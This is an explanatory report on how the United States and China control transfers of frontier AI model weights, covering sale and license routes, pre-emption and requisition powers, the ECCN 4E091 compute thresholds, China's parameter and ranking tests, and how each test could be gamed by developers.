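# Government pre-emption and export controls over transfers of frontier AI model weights

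## Model weights and the ways a state can control their transfer

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's design and the code that runs it can operate the model on suitable computers. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, which a holder can copy, sell, license, publish or lose. Governments have taken an interest in where these files go, especially those of frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date. The United States wrote an export licensing rule for weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and withdrew it in November 2026. China proposed its own licensing rule in October 2026.

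Both rules raise the broader legal question of how far a state may intervene between the holder of a model's weights and the intended recipient. It might forbid, delay or reverse the transfer, or buy the weights itself. It can make such a purchase through a pre-emption right, which is a state's legal right to take a buyer's place in an agreed sale. This right is unrelated to the American doctrine of pre-emption, under which federal law overrides state law.

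### What the file contains

An AI model is a very long series of arithmetic operations. A typical unit inside it takes several input numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …). Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so is the output. During training, a program feeds the model large amounts of data, repeatedly scoring the output and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score.

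RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes weights as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". The model's design and supporting code matter less. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), noted that developers often publish both, and that rivals can reverse-engineer them with perhaps much less effort than training new weights would take.

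The size of a model's weight file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up about one terabyte. Two bytes per parameter is also common and doubles the file size. Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* (VentureBeat) described the weights of Anthropic's Claude as a "terabyte-sized file" when the company had roughly 300 employees. Models have grown since. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at two trillion parameters or more, and reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion. At one byte per parameter, a ten-trillion-parameter model would take up about ten terabytes, which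 fits on a single large hard drive.

A copy of this file contains the same sequence of digits as the original, so it behaves as the same model when run on the same software. Whoever copies it needs a storage device and a connection but does not have to repeat the training. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

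A laboratory that sells its model weights still has a copy, whereas a firm that sells chips no longer has them. A contract can require the laboratory to delete its copies, but the buyer has to trust that it found them all. *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, an article in Fierce Network, reports that RAND counted at least five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public service to customers, and installation on a customer's own premises. A state that blocks one delivery therefore does not prevent the transfer of other copies. BIS treated weights as a greater diversion risk than chips partly because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

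### How weights pass to someone else

Suppose a laboratory keeps the weights of a one-trillion-parameter frontier model on servers in its home country. It agrees to sell them to a foreign company for $2 billion, with delivery in sixty days. As drafted, the agreement is an asset sale in which the buyer receives both legal title to the weights and a copy of the file.

The parties could reach nearly the same result with a license, under which the laboratory keeps title and the foreign company receives a copy to run on its own machines. The company then has the model in practice, whatever the contract forbids it to do. *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that China's draft distinguishes licensing from a transfer of ownership, and that it does not treat an exclusive or perpetual license as such a transfer. Discussing drug technology,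 the article advises care with purchase options and with clauses that assign ownership on breach or insolvency. Such a clause in a weights license would transfer title when the triggering event occurred, with no new sale to report.

A foreign company could also gain control of the weights without moving the file by buying the laboratory that owns them, since the new owner would decide where copies go. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup founded in China that had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that the deal was reversed after a Chinese state security review. If a laboratory went bankrupt, an administrator would sell the weights along with its other assets. The administrator would owe creditors a duty to get a good price and would most likely have no expertise in what the model can do.

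A laboratory may transfer weights without a buyer, by copying them to a server it controls abroad so that it can serve customers there quickly. BIS accepted that American developers may need to do this. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese draft would treat deploying a covered model overseas as a technology export, but that automatic licensing could be available if the Chinese provider owns the infrastructure.

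A transfer can also take place inside the laboratory's own building. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes releasing "technology" or source code (though not object code, the machine-readable form of a program) to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* counts inspection that reveals the technology as a release, and requires authorization for releases through "access information", such as a password. Export Law Blog quotes charging documents from an older case against Intevac, a company that had given a Russian employee a login to a server holding controlled hard disk drawings. The government treated the login and password as the means of release. Whether weights count as technology or as something closer to object code therefore affects whether a laboratory may need authorization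 to give foreign researchers access to them.

Anyone can download a model's weights once they are published, while theft transfers them to someone the laboratory did not choose. The RAND study identified 38 distinct methods of theft, as its co-author's company, Irregular, notes in its own *Securing AI Model Weights*.

The routes differ in what moves, in whether ownership changes, and in whom a state could approach before the event.

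| Route | What happens to the file | Does ownership change? | Whom a state can address beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to own server abroad | A copy leaves the country | No | The laboratory |
| License | The licensee receives a copy | No | Both parties |
| Sale of the weights | The buyer normally receives a copy | Yes | Both parties |
| Sale of the company | It may stay where it is | Only of the company | The shareholders and the acquirer |
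| Insolvency sale | The buyer normally receives a copy | Yes | The administrator or the court |
| Foreign employee | It may stay where it is | No | The laboratory as employer |
| Publication | Anyone can download a copy | No | The laboratory, until release |
| Theft | The thief takes a copy | No | The laboratory, about its security |

China's interim registration rules are similar. Since October 16, 2026, exporters of the listed technologies must register certain dealings in advance with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the revised export catalogue by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists these dealings as assigning ownership abroad, including by selling technical assets; licensing for use abroad, with model weights as an express example; a change of owner or actual controller to a foreign entity; and any others the ministry specifies. More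 broadly, the firm says the law can treat the same model differently depending on how it goes abroad. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release and to code sharing within a corporate group.

### Hosted access, where the weights stay put

Most people who use a frontier model never receive its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The provider runs the model on its own servers and returns the answer. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, contrasts this with open weights, which businesses can download, adapt and run on their own machines.

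A provider can immediately cut off a customer who uses a hosted model, but nobody can cut off a customer who holds the weights. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* describes this as the structural difference between the leading American models, which are closed, and the leading Chinese ones, which users can host anywhere.

Regulators have mostly respected the distinction. The 2025 American rule placed no new restriction on user applications or APIs. According to Shivam, MOFCOM said its draft would not cover access to certain AI services through APIs, websites, apps and subscription software. In older guidance on rented computing power, BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

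The distinction between transferring an item and giving remote access to it is a policy choice, and the United States departed from it twice in 2026. In June the Commerce Department used an export control order to stop foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, although no weights were being transferred. In November BIS issued a rule on remote use of advanced chips that WilmerHale reads as a significant exception to the older guidance. Hosted access also carries risk, because a customer can acquire some of a model's capability without its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

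### What each power does to the sale

In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, described ways to restrict model weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* mentions bans on wide distribution, export controls, licensing of firms that receive weights, limits on API access, and staged release. These measures limit what others can do with the weights, but none gives the government possession of them. To take possession, a state needs powers that come more from property law and emergency law than from trade law. The invented sale illustrates how these two kinds of power differ.

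A license requirement forbids the transfer until an agency approves it. The laboratory applies, naming the buyer and the destination. Under the 2025 rule, BIS would have weighed the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. Approval can carry conditions, such as where the buyer must store the file. If the agency refuses, the laboratory keeps its weights but loses the $2 billion sale, and may look for a domestic buyer. The requirement can come from a general rule or from a notice to one company, called an is-informed letter in the United States. China's interim registration is milder; Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that it informs the ministry and is not a license.

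The reach of an export control depends largely on which act requires a license. The BIS definition of an export covers sending an item out of the country and, for certain spacecraft, transferring ownership or control. The clause on ownership and control does not mention weights. If a foreign buyer took title but left the file on its American server, and no foreign person inspected it, a license requirement based only on transmission and release might not apply until the buyer asked for its copy. By contrast, the Chinese registration rule applies to the assignment of ownership itself.

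A standstill is a period in which the owner may not complete a transfer while the state decides whether to intervene. In the example, a ninety-day standstill from the date of signing would delay the sixty-day delivery by a month. A standstill is useful for weights only if it covers delivery of the file as well as the transfer of title, because a buyer that has received a copy "for evaluation" already has most of what it was paying for.

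Investment review allows a government to examine a foreign acquisition of a company, or in some systems of its assets, and to block the deal or undo it afterwards. Undoing a deal works reasonably well for shares, which the buyer can give back, but badly for a file. If a government ordered the hypothetical sale undone after delivery, the laboratory would regain title and the buyer would get its money back, but the government would have to trust the buyer's word that it had deleted every copy.

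Under a pre-emption right, once the laboratory and the foreign company have agreed terms, the government can take the buyer's place and pay the $2 billion itself. The laboratory still receives the full price, so this is less harmful to it than refusing an export license. But the right depends on a sale. Publishing the weights does not trigger it, nor does copying them to the laboratory's own server abroad, and licensing them would do so only if the law provided for it. The state also gets only what the buyer would have received under the contract. If the contract lets the laboratory keep and resell the weights, the government has paid $2 billion for one copy, and the foreign company can immediately make a new offer. A pre-emption right over weights therefore has to be combined with a ban on further transfers or a duty on the laboratory to delete its copies.

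A purchase option gives the state the right to buy model weights within a fixed period at a set or determinable price, whether or not anyone else has offered to buy them. For example, the state might have twelve months from the end of training to buy the weights for the cost of training plus a margin. It could exercise the option before or after the foreign company made an offer, and it would pay the formula price instead of the $2 billion. The difference in price is the obvious ground for dispute, because a formula based on cost could fall far below what a foreign buyer would pay. Investors who foresaw this would value the laboratory lower.

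Under requisition, the state orders the laboratory to hand over the weights without needing its agreement, and the law, rather than negotiation, determines any payment. The state can do this whether or not a sale is pending. As with any other acquisition of a copy, the laboratory would still have its own copy unless the order also took that copy or forbade its use. Only an order that did one of these would stop a foreign sale.

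First access is the lightest of these powers. The government uses or tests the model for a fixed period before general release and acquires no ownership. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary version. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense institute RUSI, describes it as letting the government preview certain models before any other organization. In the invented case, officials might spend thirty days with the model and conclude that no foreign company should have it. First access would not let them act on that conclusion. They would need a license requirement or one of the other powers to be in force before the sixty days ended.

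## Which weights a control covers

Each of these powers needs a definition of the weights it covers. A control on all weights would reach the small models inside phones and cameras, so governments have tried to single out frontier models. They can do this by the amount of computing used in training, by the number of parameters, by capability in tests, or by naming the model. A laboratory can work out the first two from its own records. Measuring capability requires testing a finished model, and officials can name a model only if they already know it exists.

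### The American entry, ECCN 4E091

The American rule of January 2025 used training compute to define which weights it covered. It added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the US control list, covering the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. BIS set the threshold no lower because smaller models were already on servers around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, put the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so the entry covered no existing model when BIS wrote it.

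To classify a model, an exporter first had to count the operations used to train it. The count included the main training run and all later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with further data, but not collecting and curating the data. BIS gave the example of a very simple model with N parameters. Each training example takes 2N operations to compute the output and another 4N to compute how the weights should change, so training on D examples takes 6ND operations. By that formula, training a one-trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold.

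Operations spent on other models could also count. If more than ten percent of the training used unpublished data generated by a single model, the exporter had to add the operations that generated the data and, if that model was itself unpublished, the operations that trained it. Suppose a laboratory trains a small model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of them on unpublished answers from its own closed model, which took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Neither figure alone reaches the threshold, but together they come to at least 1.3 × 10²⁶, so the entry would have covered the small model.

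Published weights fell outside the entry, regardless of how much training they had taken. Mondaq (2025) notes that whether a downloadable model counts as published can depend on its license terms.

The entry also excluded closed models built on published ones, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. BIS's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵. Perkins Coie reads the 25 percent as a share of the finished model's total training. On that reading, the discrepancy makes no difference, because the entry covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and 25 percent of that is 2.5 × 10²⁵.

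A further exclusion covered any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best model that anyone could download. The exporter had to work out this number, C, by assuming the most efficient published training methods and matching performance on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The working threshold was therefore 10²⁶ or C, whichever was larger. BIS added that C should not fall as algorithms improve, so that exporters would have certainty. Exporters could classify their own models by relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a classification.

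In the preamble, BIS said this exclusion was for closed models less powerful than the best open one. The legal wording instead compares training compute, and a model trained with less compute can be more powerful. Suppose that matching the best published model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a year later better methods halve the figure. The compute limit, C, stays at 2 × 10²⁶. A laboratory could then use the new methods to train a closed model with 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. That model would probably outperform every published one and still fall outside the entry.

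### China's three tests

According to ChinaTalk (2026), China's draft would cover any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), has at least two trillion parameters, or reaches a "global leading" level of capability. The controls would apply to the model's final weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and techniques for efficient training and operation.

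China's compute threshold is the same as the American one, which first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order. California also uses it in its AI safety law, SB 53. MOFCOM said it had referred to international practice when drafting the list. The largest Chinese training runs so far have reached about a fifth of this threshold.

The parameter test is the one that matters for Chinese laboratories today. Besides Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, ChinaTalk counts ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B as Chinese models above two trillion parameters. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion, and their next releases may well exceed the threshold. MOFCOM has said the control will not cover technology that is already public, which gives laboratories a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

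Under the draft, a model is at the global leading level if it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organizations or large industrial platforms. The ranking may concern overall performance, a specialized ability, how often users call the model, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft does not name a ranking body. ChinaTalk reads the definition as potentially covering any model that ranks in the top ten on a single measure, however narrow.

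### Classified benchmarks and named models

The US executive order on voluntary first access, dated June 2, 2026, shifted the test for coverage from compute to capability. It applies to "covered frontier models", which officials are to identify by benchmarks. At the end of that month, Forrest (2026) wrote in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that the government had yet to develop these benchmarks and might never publish them, because they will be classified. The order is partly meant to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, so the benchmarks will presumably test hacking ability. Secrecy makes it harder for a laboratory to tune a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents the laboratory from determining whether its own model is covered. If an export control used the same test, the parties to a $2 billion sale could sign without knowing whether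 the control covered the weights.

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that identified the controlled models by name, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials can name models immediately, without waiting for agreement on a threshold. The weakness is that laboratories choose the names. Forrest describes both models as modified versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already given to selected organizations. Mondaq reports that the department's letter was unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it covered that earlier version or would cover a successor with a different name. Comparable models from other developers would also each need their own order, and Forrest expects those developers to match these abilities soon.

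### Three invented models

The American and Chinese definitions do not always cover the same weights. The comparison below assumes that both definitions apply to three unpublished models and that none of the models used synthetic data.

| Invented model | ECCN 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered, unless C is above 3 × 10²⁶ | Covered by the compute test |
| Model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Covered by the parameter test |
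| Closed fine-tune adding 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a published model of 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Not covered | Unclear |

The 2.4-trillion-parameter model took little compute to train for its size because it uses a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. If the model uses 95 billion parameters at a time, its 2 × 10²⁵ training operations are enough for about 35 trillion tokens. A conventional model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters on the same data would need about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the American threshold. ChinaTalk argues that training compute therefore understates the power of Chinese models, because laboratories short of chips favor this design. The parameter count probably overstates it, since a model that uses 95 billion parameters at a time is unlikely to match one that uses all 2.4 trillion.

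The fine-tuned model took 1.62 × 10²⁶ operations in total, which is above the American threshold. The added training is well below a quarter of that total (about 4 × 10²⁵), so the American exclusion for models built on published ones applies. The Chinese tests, as ChinaTalk describes them, contain no such exclusion. The fine-tune exceeds their compute limit if the count includes the base model's training, but the new training alone is far below it. MOFCOM's assurance about public technology protects the base model but does not clearly extend to the new weights. The fine-tune could also meet the Chinese tests by ranking in the top ten in its specialty.

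### How the tests age and how laboratories could game them

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold stops corresponding to the same level of capability. BIS observed that private algorithmic advances already let developers of closed models get more capability from the same computing. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a laboratory could match today's 3 × 10²⁶ model in two years with 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the new model would be exempt. Larger training budgets cause the opposite problem by pushing ordinary models over the threshold. The comparison with published models in 4E091 addressed only this second problem, because it could raise the effective threshold but never lower it below 10²⁶.

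A developer could also have avoided the control by exporting a model partway through training. 4E091 counted only operations already performed, so a developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations could have sent a checkpoint abroad at 9 × 10²⁵ and finished training there. BIS partly addressed this by extending the entry to weights made abroad on chips subject to American control, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule's text. The finished model would then need a license to move again, but it would already be abroad. China's draft addresses the problem more directly by covering key checkpoints.

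Another option was to publish a base model and keep the last stage of training private. If the 25 percent refers to total training, a developer that published a base model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations could have added up to 5 × 10²⁵ more and exported the result freely. That last stage alone could have used more than twice as many operations as the largest Chinese training runs used in total.

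Parameter counts are even easier to adjust. ChinaTalk points out that laboratories choose the number and could release models with just under two trillion parameters. It is unclear whether these models would be much less capable, because laboratories could train them on more data.

A top-ten list changes as models improve, so nobody has to update a numerical threshold, but rankings disagree. Mondaq reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In the same month, evaluators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model about six months older. Rankings by use can also differ from rankings by ability. Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, so a top ten by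 traffic there could include cheap, popular models that no test of ability would place so high.

A model's rank can also change while its weights stay the same. When a competitor releases a better model, the model in tenth place becomes exportable unless another test still covers it. An unreleased model may have no public ranking, although a foreign buyer might pay most for it at that stage. To avoid the test, a laboratory could keep its model off the leaderboards until a sale had closed.

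Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the leading models solve almost every problem and their scores no longer separate them. A fixed pass mark would then cover more and more ordinary models, and a comparison such as the one in 4E091 would depend on tiny differences in score. Officials can replace old tests with harder ones, but each replacement changes the legal threshold, and if the tests are classified, a laboratory might not know that the threshold had changed.

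### Compressed, partial and combined files

The sender can also change the file before sending it. Quantization compresses the file by storing each weight with fewer bits. The sender can split the weights across several files or send only some of the weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior when loaded alongside it. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, with little or no new training. The table gives the most natural reading of each kind of test.

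| File | Training compute | Parameter count | Measured capability | Named model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Same result as the original | Same result as the original | Needs a new test | Depends on whether the order covers modified versions |
| Part of the weights | Covered if the whole model is | Depends on whether the count is of the file or the model | Cannot be tested alone | Probably covered |
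| Adapter | Depends on whether the base model's training counts | Far below the limit if counted alone | Can be tested only with its base model | Unclear |
| Merged model | Unclear how to add the training totals | Usually unchanged by averaging | Needs a new test | May escape under a new name |

For weights made abroad, the American rule expressly included fine-tuned and quantized versions, according to the text in AGORA. Quantization does not change the number of parameters, but pruning, another form of compression, deletes some of them. A laboratory could prune a model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion to bring it below the Chinese limit.

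Partial files seem to have fallen under 4E091, because it defined parameters as any value learned during training and set no minimum quantity. The security conditions for foreign data centers also addressed slow leaks by restricting any connection through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less. For a one-terabyte file, that is about 63 kilobytes per second. A capability test gives officials little help with partial files, because a fragment cannot run. If the law applied the test to each file separately, a sender could export the whole model in pieces.

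An adapter for a published model would usually have qualified for the 25 percent allowance. An adapter for a closed frontier model is harder to classify, since it took little computing to make but the system it belongs to may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Controlling it matters most when the recipient already has the base model under an earlier license, because the adapter may add abilities that the license did not cover.

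The American entry had no rule for merged models. The nearest guide is its note on synthetic data, under which an exporter counted each training operation only once. Suppose a laboratory makes two fine-tuned versions of an unpublished base model. The base took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and each version added 1.5 × 10²⁵, so each totals 9.5 × 10²⁵ and is exempt. If the laboratory averages their weights and the exporter counts the shared base once, the merged model totals 1.1 × 10²⁶ and would need a license.

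### Defining the developer instead

A law could avoid many of these problems by regulating companies. It might impose duties on any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year, whatever models it produces. Spending appears in a company's accounts and changes more slowly than training methods. A developer could not escape the duties by keeping a model just under a size limit or splitting a training run in two. The duties could cover everything the company holds, including checkpoints, adapters and unpublished training methods, and officials would know whom to contact before any sale.

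The 2025 US rule already worked partly this way for recipients. Foreign data center operators that wanted approved status had to meet standards for ownership, staff vetting and record-keeping, and many of the conditions also applied to their parent companies and subsidiaries. BIS also believed that developers kept tight control over their most advanced closed weights, which suggests that regulators would have few companies to supervise under a law aimed at developers.

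A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model's weights are. If the law covered all of a large laboratory's weights, the laboratory would need permission to export even a harmless translation model. A small company may spend very little to fine-tune a powerful published model for dangerous work. Developers could also move weights into a new subsidiary, so the law would have to treat related companies as one.

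For transfers, the main objection to a spending test is that weights can outlast their developer's active work. The foreign buyer in the invented sale may develop nothing itself, and a bankrupt laboratory may have stopped all research months before its administrator sells the weights. A control that applied only to active developers would cover neither. A spending test is therefore better suited to duties that come before a transfer, such as securing the weights and notifying the government of a planned sale. The law would still need a test of the model itself to decide which weights need permission to leave the country.

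## United States export licensing for weights

A definition of frontier weights has legal effect only within a licensing system, which in the United States is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS issues the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and they cover civilian goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. An exporter has to work out whether the regulations apply to an item, what kind of item it is, whether the control list includes it, and whether the planned act is an export. If so, the exporter looks for an exception and, if none applies, requests a license. The January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, specified how each of these steps applied to frontier weights.

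### Whether the regulations apply

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to items inside the United States and to American-made items wherever they are. They also apply to foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content, and to some that are made directly with certain American technology or equipment, called foreign direct products. Weights that a laboratory trains in California are therefore subject to the EAR, and remain so after a buyer copies them to a server in Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security can require a license for these weights, but they do not need one merely because they are subject to the EAR.

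Most published technology and software falls outside the EAR. An item counts as published when the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. Once a laboratory has posted model weights for anyone to download, no one needs a license under the EAR to send a copy abroad, and the laboratory generally does not need permission to post them. Transferring weights privately to one recipient is not publication, even if the transfer is free.

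Because the 2025 rule excluded open weights, a laboratory that could not get a license to sell its weights to one company in Brazil could lawfully have published them for anyone to download. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that leaving open weights uncontrolled was consistent with its general practice, and cited NTIA's 2024 report on open weights.

BIS could narrow the exclusion, because it is part of the regulations. It has already done so for certain encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make gun parts. The gun files are the closer precedent because, like model weights, they matter for what a machine can do with them rather than for what a reader can learn from them.

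### Technology, source code or object code

The EAR divide intangible items into technology and software. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce, operate or otherwise use an item. Software consists of programs, which are sequences of instructions for a computer. A program can be source code, which people write and read, or object code, which machines execute.

Weights do not clearly belong to any of these classes. The file contains numbers and no instructions, so it is hard to call it a program. But BIS described AI models as software programs made up of mathematical operations. On that view, the weights are a component of a program that nobody can read, so they resemble object code. They also fit the definition of technology, because they are information that a computer needs to operate the model.

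BIS classified the weights of covered models as technology rather than software by assigning them ECCN 4E091. The first digit of an ECCN is the category, with 4 for computers, and the letter is the type of item, with D for software and E for technology.

Whether weights are classed as technology or object code matters most for a laboratory's foreign employees, because the deemed export rule covers only technology. The rule does not treat American permanent residents as foreign persons. BIS can also exempt deemed exports from a particular license requirement, as it did in its advanced chip controls. Now that BIS has removed 4E091, no entry expressly classifies weights as either technology or object code.

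### The list and the license requirement

An exporter next compares the item with the entries on the Commerce Control List. Each entry states the reasons for control, which determine the destinations that require a license. An item subject to the EAR that matches no entry is called EAR99. Most EAR99 exports need no license, but an exporter still needs one for embargoed countries, for many companies on the government's Entity List, and for uses such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

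Entry 4E091 required a license for every destination. BIS gave diversion as the main reason. Press reports had identified Chinese companies that used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and BIS feared that companies would obtain weights the same way. It thought some risk remained even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls. A worldwide requirement let BIS attach conditions to low-risk transfers as well as refuse dangerous ones.

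BIS also argued that slowing the spread of the most advanced weights would give time to understand the risks of each generation of models more fully, and to develop safety measures, before the weights were distributed worldwide. Foreign customers would have hosted access in the meantime. This argument supports delay rather than permanent denial, and it applies equally to a standstill.

### Exports, reexports and transfers within a country

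The 2025 rule required a license for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends the item out of the United States or releases it to a foreign person in the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes its end use or end user within one foreign country. If the foreign company in the hypothetical $2 billion sale received the weights in Japan, the delivery would be an export. Sending a copy to its office in India would be a reexport, and reselling the weights to another company in Tokyo would be an in-country transfer. U.S. controls formally apply to every copy, but BIS learns of a later copy only if someone reports or detects it.

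Hosted use of a model is normally not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. But BIS found no export when foreign users ran software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, software license key or controlled technology.

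Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. Giving someone the key requires the same authorization as giving them the readable file. A laboratory could probably use this exclusion to place an encrypted copy on its own server near the buyer while it waited for a license, then send only the key after approval. If BIS refused the license, the government would depend on the laboratory to keep the key secret and delete the copy.

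### Exceptions for allied companies

A license exception lets a company export without applying for a license if it meets the exception's conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule created one called Artificial Intelligence Authorization for companies based in the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced models in ways that served common security interests.

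According to the text in AGORA, the exception depended on where the company, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were located. Companies from the listed places could also hold covered weights in most other countries if they stored them in a facility that met three of the rule's security guidelines. The following cases show how this would have worked for weights covered by 4E091.

| Buyer | Where the file would go | Result |
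|---|---|---|
| Japanese company | Japan | No license needed |
| Japanese company | Its data center in Brazil | No license needed if the storage met the security guidelines |
| Japanese company | Its data center in China | License needed |
| Swiss company | Its subsidiary in Germany | License needed |
| Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company | Japan | License needed |

An American laboratory could use the same exception to copy its own weights to a secure data center in Brazil and serve customers from there. Brazilian companies could then use the model at full speed without possessing its weights.

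The exception required less paperwork for weights than for chips. A chip buyer had to certify how it would use the chips, and for large orders BIS received the certificate before shipment. For weights, the exporter only had to tell the recipient the ECCN. BIS might therefore never have learned of a $2 billion sale to a Japanese company. A government that wanted to delay such a sale or take the buyer's place would have needed a separate rule requiring that it be notified of the sale.

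### How officials review an application

If no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS for a license, and BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The regulations set a review policy for each control. Under a case-by-case policy, officials weigh the facts without presuming approval or denial. A presumption of denial means they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it.

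BIS adopted a presumption of denial for weights under 4E091 where no exception applied. The recipient's security commitments could still count in an applicant's favor, but few laboratories would have agreed to a sale that depended on overcoming the presumption. In practice, companies covered by an exception could receive frontier weights with little formality, while others most likely could not receive them at all.

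### Weights trained abroad

A laboratory could have avoided a rule limited to American-made weights by training its models abroad, so BIS added a foreign direct product rule for weights. BIS had originally developed this kind of rule for goods from foreign factories that used American equipment. The new version treated a data center, or a major part of one, as the factory and the weights as its product.

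The rule applied to weights that met the definition in 4E091 if the foreign plant that produced them was subject to the EAR and listed as an advanced chip or computer. It covered every destination, whether or not an American company had any part in the training.

A Swiss laboratory that trained a closed frontier model in Zurich on controlled chips would have needed an American license to sell the weights to another company in Zurich, because Switzerland was not on the list of allies. A French laboratory could have sold the weights of such a model to a Danish company under the exception, but would have needed a license to sell them to a Polish one. Washington would have had more control than France over the export of a French model. The rule's reach depended on the market position of American chips and would have shrunk as laboratories found other suppliers.

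BIS also warned companies that rent out computing power about customers from outside the listed places. If a provider helped such a customer train a covered model, BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would take the weights to its home country without a license. The provider had to ask about the customer's plans and either apply for any required license or tell the customer of its duty to do so. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) argues that this warning effectively restricted some cloud services for Chinese AI developers, which earlier chip rules had not covered.

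### Objections and the decision not to enforce the rule

The rule divided the industry almost immediately. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that some industry leaders predicted it would damage America's competitive position, while others praised its limits on what adversaries could obtain. The list of allies was a particular grievance because it left out Iceland, Israel and much of the European Union, as the Mondaq article points out. These countries faced restrictions on chips as well as weights.

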